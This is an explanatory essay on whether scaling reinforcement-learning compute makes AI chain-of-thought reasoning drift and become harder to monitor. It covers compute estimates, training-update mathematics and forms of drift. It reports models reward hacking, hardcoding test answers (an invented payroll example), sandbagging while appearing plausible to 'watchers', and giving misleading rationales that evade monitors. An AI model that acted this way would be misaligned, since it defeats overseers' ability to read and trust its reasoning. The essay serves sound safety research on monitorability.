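# Does the growth of reinforcement-learning compute make AI reasoning unreadable faster?

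## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to drift or become unreadable?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer or takes an action. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT), and on a hard problem it can run to tens of thousands of words. Older chat models produced similar text when users asked them to think step by step. Reasoning models learn to produce it through reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the model is updated to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

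The chain of thought is more than a commentary on the answer. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, networks that compute each token (a word or piece of a word) by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result that appears near the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. A person who reads the text can therefore hope to learn how the model reached its answer, but may not understand what they read. Korbak and colleagues grant that a model could give its tokens meanings nobody can decode. They expect current models not to, because earlier training on human writing leaves a strong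 tendency to use words roughly as people do.

The worry is that RL wears this tendency down, and a single update shows how little there is in the procedure to protect it.

### One step of training

Take the question of how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24, and a short program can check it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published an unusually full account of what happens to such a question in training. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, writes sixteen separate attempts, each with its own chain of thought and its own final answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, in the plain description that Science News gives in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A smaller matter of form also counts: the model earns a reward for placing its reasoning between two markers. If all sixteen attempts do so, that part cancels out, because the next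 calculation compares each attempt with its group:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts reach 24 and twelve do not. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the four correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the other twelve. Other terms in the formula limit how much the model changes.

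Every token in an attempt gets the same number, so a stray Chinese word gets the same +1.73 as the line that factorises 360. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) compares this to an athlete who happens to win in red socks and keeps wearing them. A quirk becomes more common if it turns up more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, whether because it helps or by luck. If it turns up equally often in both, it gains nothing on average.

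DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 512 attempts at 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward never depended on whether a person could follow the reasoning. The developers chose this because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They reported that the resulting reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese.

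For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. Because this reward only counts words, English nonsense would earn the full reward when the target language is English. By contrast, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* repeats the company's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Such commitments reflect a concern, also discussed by Korbak and colleagues, that a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks will learn to write reasoning that looks right, regardless of how it reached the answer.

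### Readable, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0 to 4, where 4 is a text that is easy to follow throughout and in the language of the user's question, and 0 is gibberish or a text in a different language. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4 if a reader can follow it. The paper separately grades coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. A chain of thought written entirely in a language other than the user's can therefore score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, if it includes every step.

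A model's reasoning drifts when its text moves away from ordinary human language during training. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, classes compressed ungrammatical sentences, mixtures of languages and invented languages as drift. It classes steganography, in which ordinary-looking text carries a hidden message, separately. Drift doesn't necessarily make the text much harder to read, since a sentence can lose its articles and stay clear.

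A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can measure this directly, as Emmons and colleagues point out, because nobody can yet read the network's internal computation as a line of reasoning and compare it with the text. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways the text can go wrong. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible argument for it (post-hoc rationalisation), conceal information in text that seems interpretable (encoded reasoning), or reason internally instead of in the text (internalised reasoning). Only some of these would look odd to a reader.

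Monitorability is the more practical notion. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, and the property might be whether the agent cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint. A monitorability score depends on both the agent and the monitor. Some agents reveal less to any monitor, but a more capable monitor also extracts more from the same text, so a change in the score does not by itself show that the text has changed.

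Two further terms describe what a model could do if it had a motive to hide its reasoning. CoT controllability is how well it can follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning text. OpenAI measures it with over 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with an instruction such as writing the reasoning only in lowercase or avoiding a certain keyword. A low score is reassuring if we assume that a model that can't keep capital letters out of its reasoning would also struggle to keep out evidence of misconduct. This assumption is reasonable, but the test is still only an indirect measure of whether a model could hide misconduct.

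No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing out a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures it by how long tasks take people. A model with a ten-minute horizon succeeds half the time, without written reasoning, on tasks that typically take a person ten minutes. As this horizon lengthens, the model needs written reasoning as working memory for fewer tasks, and a legible chain of thought may then have little to do with the answer.

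OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an exchange that involves several of these properties. The testers asked a history question and told the model to think about anything else in its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and then gave the correct answer. The reasoning was legible and completely under the model's control, but it covered none of the work behind the answer, so the answer must have come from somewhere other than the written text.

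An invented case separates legibility from monitorability. Suppose a model has to speed up a slow routine in a company's payroll software. It discovers that the tests try only three inputs, so it stores the three expected answers and returns those. Its chain of thought might read:

> The routine is slow because it recalculates the tax bands for every employee. A lookup table avoids the repeated work. I will add one and run the tests. All tests pass.

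Or it might read:

> tests only 3 case. real fix long, skip skip. tabla w/ 3 answer hardcode, vantage vantage. other payroll wrong but watchers check 3 → pass, done.

The first text is fully legible, but it omits the decisive fact that the table holds only the three tested cases, so a monitor that saw nothing else would not flag it. The second text is messy, but any monitor can tell from it that the model is cheating.

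Real models produce both readable reasoning that misleads and ungrammatical reasoning that can still be understood. OpenAI found that on coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modularisation of the code, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way round the constraint. On some health questions, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. 1a3orn quotes OpenAI's o3 planning, in broken English, to do badly on a task on purpose, and the intent is still clear: "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers".

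Still, the two properties are not independent. The second payroll text reveals what the model is doing only because "hardcode", "wrong" and "pass" keep their usual meanings. If those words had drifted too, the monitor would have had no evidence to use.

### The forms drift takes

Dropped grammar is the mildest form of drift. A GPT-5.5 trace in OpenAI's system card for Astra begins "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction", and an English speaker can fill in the missing words. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before its release, found that its reasoning was more compressed than its predecessors' and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear, but was still generally understandable. The Institute expected context to clear up some of these phrases but not others. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on LessWrong, compares such reasoning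 to a person's private notes, which are hard for others to read even though the writer isn't trying to hide anything.

Changes in what words mean are harder to catch. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's RL training. The model rarely used them at first. Later it used them more, and more often to mean whoever or whatever might be grading or overseeing it from outside the task. Finding these terms took extensive manual reading. GPT-5 similarly used "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. Such changes may be worse for monitoring than gibberish, because a reader can misunderstand "scoreboard" in an otherwise normal sentence without noticing that anything is lost.

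Reasoning can also contain filler. Some o3 traces repeat "disclaim", "illusions" or "overshadows" ten or more times in a row, and 1a3orn reports that "marinade" was over 8,000 times more frequent in o3's reasoning about science puzzles than in normal human text. It is unclear whether these words serve a purpose. They could be accidents that training reinforced along with good reasoning, or they could help the model break out of an unproductive line of thought.

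Language mixing, which DeepSeek-AI reported, is the easiest fault to undo, because Chinese words in an English sentence keep their usual meanings. A multilingual monitor may lose no information. Emmons and colleagues still count it against legibility because they measure what the human user can follow, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what monitors in general could understand.

### Why the speed matters

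In a position paper with about forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, Korbak and colleagues argue that access to a model's reasoning is a rare but fragile opportunity for safety. Their evidence that it is useful comes largely from cases where it exposed misbehavior. Models that exploited flaws in their reward functions or fell for malicious instructions on a website often wrote down what they were doing, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". They list further scaling of RL among the threats to this access. Older training methods shaped models almost entirely through text that people had written or judged, while rewards for correct outcomes lack that tie to human language. The other threats they list are direct training on the reasoning text, indirect pressure from training on the final outputs, and new architectures that can reason without words.

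Developers already depend on being able to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work, including its chains of thought, and its internal system can page staff who may stop a job. A destructive act can often be detected from the model's actions alone, but actions are much less informative when a model does poor work on purpose, because deliberate and honest failures can look the same from outside.

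Substitutes for reading a model's reasoning exist in early form, such as methods that read its internal activations or train it to confess. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and covers audits before release, monitoring in use and the investigation of incidents afterwards. It concludes that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken, and that the newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss. There may be time to develop them if legibility declines over a decade, but there would be very little if it declines over two or three generations of models, each a few months apart. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) already reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

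The speed of drift may depend on RL compute, the number of arithmetic operations developers use to generate attempts and update the model. RL compute grew about tenfold every few months in 2024 and 2025, and the first question is whether growth at that pace makes reasoning unreadable faster. That pace could last only until RL runs were as large as the largest training runs of any kind, so the second question is whether drift would slow once compute growth did. The third is how drift depends on sample efficiency, meaning how much a model improves for each attempt it trains on. Better algorithms might change the model's language more with each attempt, in which case drift could stay fast after compute growth had slowed. Or they might bring a model to the same ability in fewer updates, giving its language fewer chances to drift.

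## How fast has RL compute grown, and when must it slow?

The claim that RL compute grew tenfold every few months rests mainly on two OpenAI models. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, its first full reasoning model, and trained o3 with ten times as much compute. Josh You made this comparison in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, and concluded that such growth could continue for perhaps a year.

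The tenfold figure comes from a chart in OpenAI's livestream announcing o3. The chart plots o1's and o3's AIME scores against training compute, but the presenters did not say whether this meant RL compute or all training compute. Josh You thinks it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That score would be surprising if so little compute covered all of the model's training. His reasoning is sound, but the chart covers only one interval between two releases.

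The evidence for a second tenfold step is weaker. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), observes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on coding and science benchmarks. The gap between o1 and o3 was about the same size, so Ord suggests that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. Better algorithms or a better base model could also explain GPT-5's advantage.

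### How large the RL stage was at the start

When this growth had to slow also depends on how far RL compute was below the compute used in the largest training runs. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation, and by early 2025 the largest runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of that was used for pretraining, the stage before RL in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Without an absolute figure for the RL compute of o1 or o3, Josh You turned to models whose developers had disclosed more.

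The most useful of these was DeepSeek-R1, which scored close to o1 on benchmarks. Ege Erdil had estimated for Epoch AI that R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, about 20% of what DeepSeek spent on pretraining the base model. Josh You warns that o1 may have been a bigger model and that OpenAI and DeepSeek may have trained their models with different efficiency.

The estimate may also be much too high. It assumes that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. DeepSeek reports that the average length of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over most of the run. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the attempts would total 53 billion tokens, roughly a fortieth of Erdil's figure. R1 went through further RL of its own, but that would have to be far larger than the R1-Zero run to make up the difference. If the lower count is right,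 RL compute was roughly 0.5% of pretraining compute.

The estimate for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra is firmer because Nvidia reported the chip time for the RL stage, 140,000 hours on H100s. Josh You assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed and estimates that the stage used about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model that Ultra was built on. The error in this conversion is probably a factor of two or so.

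Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less RL compute. Its RL stage had 90 steps with 512 attempts each. Josh You estimated by eye from a graph that the attempts averaged about 10,000 tokens, which makes about 460 million tokens in all. A standard rule of thumb, 6 FLOP per parameter per token, gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for this 14-billion-parameter model. Even if his estimate is off by a factor of three, the total stays near or below 10²⁰ FLOP.

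Neither model is a good guide to o1, however. Before RL, both were trained on worked reasoning from other reasoning models (R1 for Nvidia's, o3-mini for Microsoft's), so they began RL with much of the ability that o1 had to develop through it. They do show that a strong benchmark score is a poor indicator of how much RL a model has had.

Josh You's last clue is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, that spending "$1M instead of $0.1M" was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions. The two small sums may only be illustrations, and Amodei could only guess at what competitors spent. But hundreds of millions of dollars would have bought roughly 10²⁶ FLOP at the time, so the remark implies that RL used far less compute than the largest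 training runs.

Josh You concluded that RL compute was probably less than three orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) behind. The lower token count for DeepSeek would have put a model like R1 nearly four OOMs behind.

### The ceiling

RL is one part of a model's training, so RL compute equals total training compute multiplied by RL's share of it. Counted in OOMs, the two growth rates add:

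growth of RL compute = growth of total training compute + growth of RL's share

The second term can be large only while RL's share of training compute is small. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for RL can increase RL compute tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. If RL already takes 50%, the same increase would require 5.5 times as much total compute.

Tenfold every four months is 3 OOM a year. Josh You put the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, or 0.6 OOM. RL compute was therefore gaining on them by 2.4 OOM a year, and at that rate a gap of 2 OOM closes in ten months. The answer depends on the pace and on the starting gap, and neither is known well:

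| RL's starting gap | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 2 OOM | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 3 OOM | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 4 OOM | 14 months | 20 months | 27 months |

Large errors in the starting point make little difference to when RL compute catches up. If Erdil's figure for R1 is right, RL compute growing at the middle pace from January 2025 would have caught up around the end of 2025. If the true figure was forty times smaller, that would have happened in the late summer of 2026.

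Near the ceiling, RL compute has only a little room for extra growth. Raising RL's share from 10% to 50% multiplies RL compute by five, or 0.7 OOM, and a developer can do it only once. At the early pace, that is less than three months' growth. Going from 50% to 100% would add another 0.3 OOM and leave nothing for pretraining. Once RL's share stops rising, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. At fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes twenty months instead of four.

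Counting in FLOP also makes the ceiling look further away than it is, because developers pay for chip time, and chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. Much of RL consists of generating attempts token by token, which often leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of peak speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. If a model's training used equal FLOP for both, RL would therefore take up two thirds of the chip time.

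Growth could also have stalled before it reached the ceiling. RL needs hard problems whose answers a grader can check, and Josh You doubted that developers could find or generate enough varied ones. Developers may also have to run many side experiments to learn which problems and rewards work, which leaves fewer chips for the main run.

### Did the slowdown come?

Josh You expected RL to catch up with the largest runs by 2026, and at some developers it appears to have done so. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that Ord reads as showing equal compute for RL and pretraining. A chart from a launch video is weaker evidence than a FLOP count, but if Ord is right, xAI reached parity early. In October 2025, Ord judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic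 had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the labs were still intent on scaling RL compute and that major gains were coming from it. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026), a vendor's blog post, the coding company Cursor disclosed that RL for its model Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining the base model had. The post also claims that the same is true at frontier labs generally, but the Cursor case can't establish this, because a company that starts from a finished base model and trains it for one kind of work has good reason to put most of its compute into RL.

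By late 2026, the cost of RL had also become a barrier to outsiders. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the resources needed for post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) were quickly moving out of most researchers' reach, as those for pretraining had been at the start of 2023.

A figure from Anthropic limits how much RL compute most of its 2026 models can have used. In December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier of capability, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some much less, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that McCandlish later confirmed on Twitter that the total includes RL. Vladimir Nesov points out in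 a reply that "most" allows for bigger models, such as Mythos and Fable.

If Anthropic's RL compute in January 2025 was similar to Erdil's estimate for R1 and grew tenfold every four months, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine months, before any of the 2026 models came out. If it started forty times lower, it would have taken fifteen months, until the spring of 2026. So for most Claude models, the early pace almost certainly ended by some point in 2026.

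A similar calculation applies to the other developers, including those that have disclosed nothing comparable. At the early pace, RL compute would have grown more than 500,000-fold in the 23 months from January 2025 to December 2026. Starting from 6 × 10²³ FLOP, one RL run would now need about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the price Josh You uses, $6 million for DeepSeek's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, that run would cost nearly $700 billion. With the lower figure for R1, it would cost about $17 billion, which is still an unlikely sum for a single run, even allowing for cheaper chips. So we can safely infer that growth has slowed. When it slowed at each company, and how fast RL compute is growing today, are much less certain.

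OpenAI's recent disclosures give only indirect evidence about the growth of RL compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which is their error in predicting unseen text or code after pretraining. This loss does not depend on the RL stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. So if two models have the same loss but different abilities, something other than better pretraining must explain the difference. GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and credits much of the gain to RL. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*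 (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. This is consistent with RL's share of compute rising quickly in that period. But we can't infer the share from it, because an RL stage that uses little compute can produce large gains, as Amodei's remark and the Phi-4 figures suggest.

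In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If bigger pretraining runs caused this, total training compute has grown and RL compute can grow with it. If better algorithms caused it, the limit on RL compute may have barely risen. The loss figures are compatible with either explanation, and Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss.

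The ceiling may also be rising more slowly than Josh You assumed. The fourfold annual rate dates from 2025, when the largest runs already exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. A year of growth at that rate would have taken them past 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but some of the models with which Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their runs may well be larger. Still, a developer that can improve its models without larger runs has less reason to pay for them, and RL compute then grows more slowly too.

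In the longer run, the limit is the supply of chips. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can expand faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a few more years, because other companies still hold most of those chips. Continued scaling after that would require an economic transformation. As with RL's share of training, increasing a lab's share of the world's compute gives a one-time gain. A lab that went from a tenth to half would gain 0.7 OOM, and its compute would then grow only as fast as the world's total.

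### Is more RL worth the price?

A developer could also stop scaling RL before it runs out of compute, because the returns no longer justify the cost. Ord argues that this point is near. He starts from a two-panel chart that OpenAI published with o1. One panel shows AIME scores rising as the model gets more RL training, and the other shows them rising as the finished model spends more compute on each question (inference compute), mostly by reasoning for longer. About a hundred times more inference compute raises the score from roughly 20% to 80%, but about a hundred times more RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take twice as many orders of magnitude, a 10,000-fold increase.

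Ord finds some confirmation in the o3 chart, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. As a rule of thumb, then, ten times more RL compute improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

Increasing RL compute tenfold added little to total training compute while RL was small. If pretraining compute is 1, raising RL from 0.01 to 0.1 lifts the total from 1.01 to 1.1, an increase of about 9%, and spares users from paying for three times as much reasoning on every question. Once RL equals pretraining, the same tenfold step takes RL from 1 to 10 and the total from 2 to 11, a 5.5-fold increase. If total compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes about fifteen months. The next tenfold step in RL multiplies the total by about nine.

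Ord also estimates that RL would have to grow a millionfold to match one past jump between GPT generations, each of which took about a hundred times more pretraining. This estimate is much less certain because it combines the reading of the o1 chart with a separate rough estimate that a hundredfold increase in training is worth a thousandfold increase in inference. An error in either compounds over six orders of magnitude.

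Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that even the 10,000-fold figure should be treated with caution, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 chart and the slopes depend on a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the group-comparison method behind DeepSeek-R1, although at much smaller scales than o1's. If a method doubled the slope of OpenAI's RL line, the climb from 20% to 80% would need 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times. OpenAI had little reason to look for such savings when it developed o1 and o3, because RL was then a small part of the cost.

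The same reply points out that RL lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of extra inference. Inference can't substitute for RL on these tasks, so a comparison based on AIME leaves out part of what developers are paying for. Ord is right, though, that such tasks often need long reasoning as well, so developers must pay for that inference in addition to the RL training.

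Part of the poor return may come from attempts getting longer. When the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number of updates, as it roughly did for R1-Zero, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more updates, which by itself would halve the slope of a curve plotted against compute. Developers can counter this by keeping attempts short. Longer attempts also mean that a tenfold rise in RL compute need not give a model's language ten times as many chances to change.

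The cost arithmetic in Ord's argument does not depend on the slope. Once RL is half of training, a tenfold increase in RL is expensive whatever it achieves, and that is enough to end the early pace. The slope does affect what developers do next. If better methods keep improving the return, developers can keep getting more out of RL while its raw compute grows slowly. One measure of this is effective RL compute, which is raw RL compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If efficiency tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, and raw compute grew fourfold, effective RL compute would grow twelvefold a year, or 1.1 OOM. With the same growth in raw compute, efficiency would have to improve about 250-fold every year to sustain the 3 OOM a year of the o1-to-o3 period. McCandlish does expect algorithms to improve faster as AI systems take over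 more of the research.

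## Why would more RL change the language of reasoning, and what holds it back?

Growth in RL compute affects the legibility of a model's reasoning only if the extra training changes how the model writes. The basic RL update reinforces whatever style the successful attempts happen to use, so how far a style spreads depends on how strongly it correlates with success and on the number of updates.

### How a style spreads

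Two groups worked on the mathematics of this in late 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. It is an identity, so any correct account of how common a trait becomes must agree with it:

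ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Suppose a model writes its reasoning in either a terse or a plain style. The score s is 1 for a terse attempt and 0 for a plain one, so the average score T is the share of attempts that are terse. ΔT is the change in T over one update. The weight ω is the factor by which the update multiplies an attempt's probability. Cov is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if the update favours terse attempts. E is an average over the attempts the model would have written before the update, and Δs is any change in the score of the same text.

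Suppose 20% of attempts are terse, and an update multiplies the probability of a terse attempt by 1.004 on average and that of a plain attempt by 0.999. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.004 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.0008, so the terse share rises from 20% to 20.08%. The last term is zero because a terse text stays terse whichever version of the model wrote it. That term would matter if the trait were "refers to the grader", because the word "scoreboard" can come to refer to the grader while the text stays the same. A word count would miss this change.

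Terseness may spread because it helps, or only because it tends to accompany something else that helps. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads without being a target of the reward a hitchhiker. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, they rewarded only a hidden quality. A trait positively correlated with that quality became more common, and a negatively correlated one became rarer. A trait that no response had could not spread. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, rewarding only correct answers. Their estimates from the equation closely matched the change in how far wrong hints swayed the model. The match shows that about two thousand sampled responses per update are enough to estimate the equation's terms, but it doesn't test the equation itself, which is true by algebra. The equation can't be used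 to forecast, because ω compares the model before an update with the model after it.

For a forecast we need a rule that predicts the change from the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one for the group-comparison method that DeepSeek used:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, L is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and t is the number of training batches. The advantage g is the behaviour's average reward minus that of the alternatives, divided by the standard deviation of reward within a group. If terse attempts succeed 60% of the time and plain ones 50%, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and g is about 0.2. The product κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The report's predictions of reward gains used a constant fitted to one run.

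The factor p makes a rare style grow very slowly, because it has few chances to earn a reward. Suppose a style that starts in 10% of attempts needs 1,000 updates to reach 50%. By this equation, a style with the same advantage needs about 8,000 updates if it starts in 1% of attempts, and about 76,000 if it starts in 0.1%. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 updates. For rare styles, the number of updates needed is roughly proportional to 1/(g × starting share). With ten times more updates, a style could therefore reach 50% even if it started out ten times rarer or helped a tenth as much.

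This is the best general reason to expect longer RL to produce stranger language. But it is a simplification, because it treats each style separately, and a network that learns one habit often picks up related ones.

### Compression

Long reasoning uses a lot of compute, so a developer may add a length penalty, which reduces the reward for each token used. If two attempts are both right, the shorter one then gets the higher advantage. Some attempts are shorter because they skip a pointless check, and others because they drop articles and verbs, and the update reinforces both habits.

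The strength of this pressure depends on how many problems the model has already mastered. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens. In a group where only four of sixteen attempts are right, saving 2,000 tokens adds 0.02 to the reward, while a right answer adds 1. When all sixteen are right, their rewards differ only because of length. If half of them take 8,000 tokens and half take 6,000, their rewards are 0.92 and 0.94. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, so saving 2,000 tokens counts for nearly as much as a right answer did in the harder group. A developer can avoid this by skipping groups in which every attempt succeeds, or by not dividing by the standard deviation.

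Compression thus grows with the size of the penalty, the share of mastered problems and the number of updates. It stops when a shorter text would cause errors that lower the reward more than the saved tokens raise it. More RL compute brings the text to this minimum length sooner but can't shorten it further. The minimum can fall as no-CoT capability improves, because the model can then leave out steps it used to have to write down.

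A context limit, by contrast, puts pressure on attempts near the limit and hardly affects the rest, because the training system cuts off attempts that run past it and these usually score zero. A developer with more compute can raise the limit, as DeepSeek-AI did late in R1-Zero's training, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which studies RL on problems with checkable answers, finds that allowing longer contexts in training may hamper gains in monitorability even when it improves performance.

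### Chance

If a habit that has no effect on success appears in half the attempts in a batch of 512, those attempts will still do better or worse than the others by chance, typically by about 0.09 standard deviations. When they do better, the update reinforces the habit just as it would a useful one.

Good and bad luck partly cancel, so the total effect of luck grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a real advantage grows in proportion to that number. Over 10,400 updates, luck would add up to about 9 in these units, and a real advantage of 0.2 would add up to about 2,080. For a habit this common, luck would outweigh a real advantage only if the advantage were smaller than about 0.001.

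Using more compute for larger batches further reduces random drift. If a developer uses ten times more compute to make each batch ten times larger, and keeps the number of updates the same, the drift shrinks by about two thirds. Chance matters more for rare words, because few attempts contain them. A word that appears in 5 of 512 attempts will seem to help or hurt by about 0.45 standard deviations through luck alone. That may be enough to make an odd word more common at first, but it would not explain a steady rise over thousands of updates.

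Some evidence suggests that the main effect of RL on a network is much steadier than a random walk. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) separates the total change in a model's weights into components and finds that a single dominant direction accounts for almost all of the gain in reasoning ability. The weights move in that direction roughly in proportion to training time. However, this result is about ability, and changes in the remaining directions could still make the wording of the reasoning drift.

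Without a reward for ordinary wording, nothing corrects random shifts away from it. Chance alone therefore causes some drift, but it is probably a minor cause in a long run with large batches.

### Useful shorthand

Shorthand can also help a model solve problems. Suppose a model often fails because it sticks with a bad approach, and in some attempts it writes an odd word just before starting again. If the word makes a fresh start more likely, attempts that contain it succeed more often, and the RL update makes the word more common. The word can then come to mean "drop this and start again". Because the same network writes and reads the word, it can work even if people don't understand it.

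According to the equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this pressure grows with the number of updates, the advantage the shorthand gives and how common it was at the start. The pressure should therefore favour shorthand people already use, such as telegraphic notes and mathematical symbols, long before it favours a new code. *Select and Improve* (2026) supports this for problem-solving strategies. It finds that RL can train a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, and that selecting a strategy can matter more than improving one.

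A new code can develop gradually, though. A model might first use "watchers" for people who check a result, then for automatic tests, then for anything that could affect its score. Each new use only has to be close enough to the last that the model sometimes produces it. A style too rare to be selected at the start of training can become common enough later because an intermediate style has spread. The earlier calculation leaves this out because it started from a fixed share.

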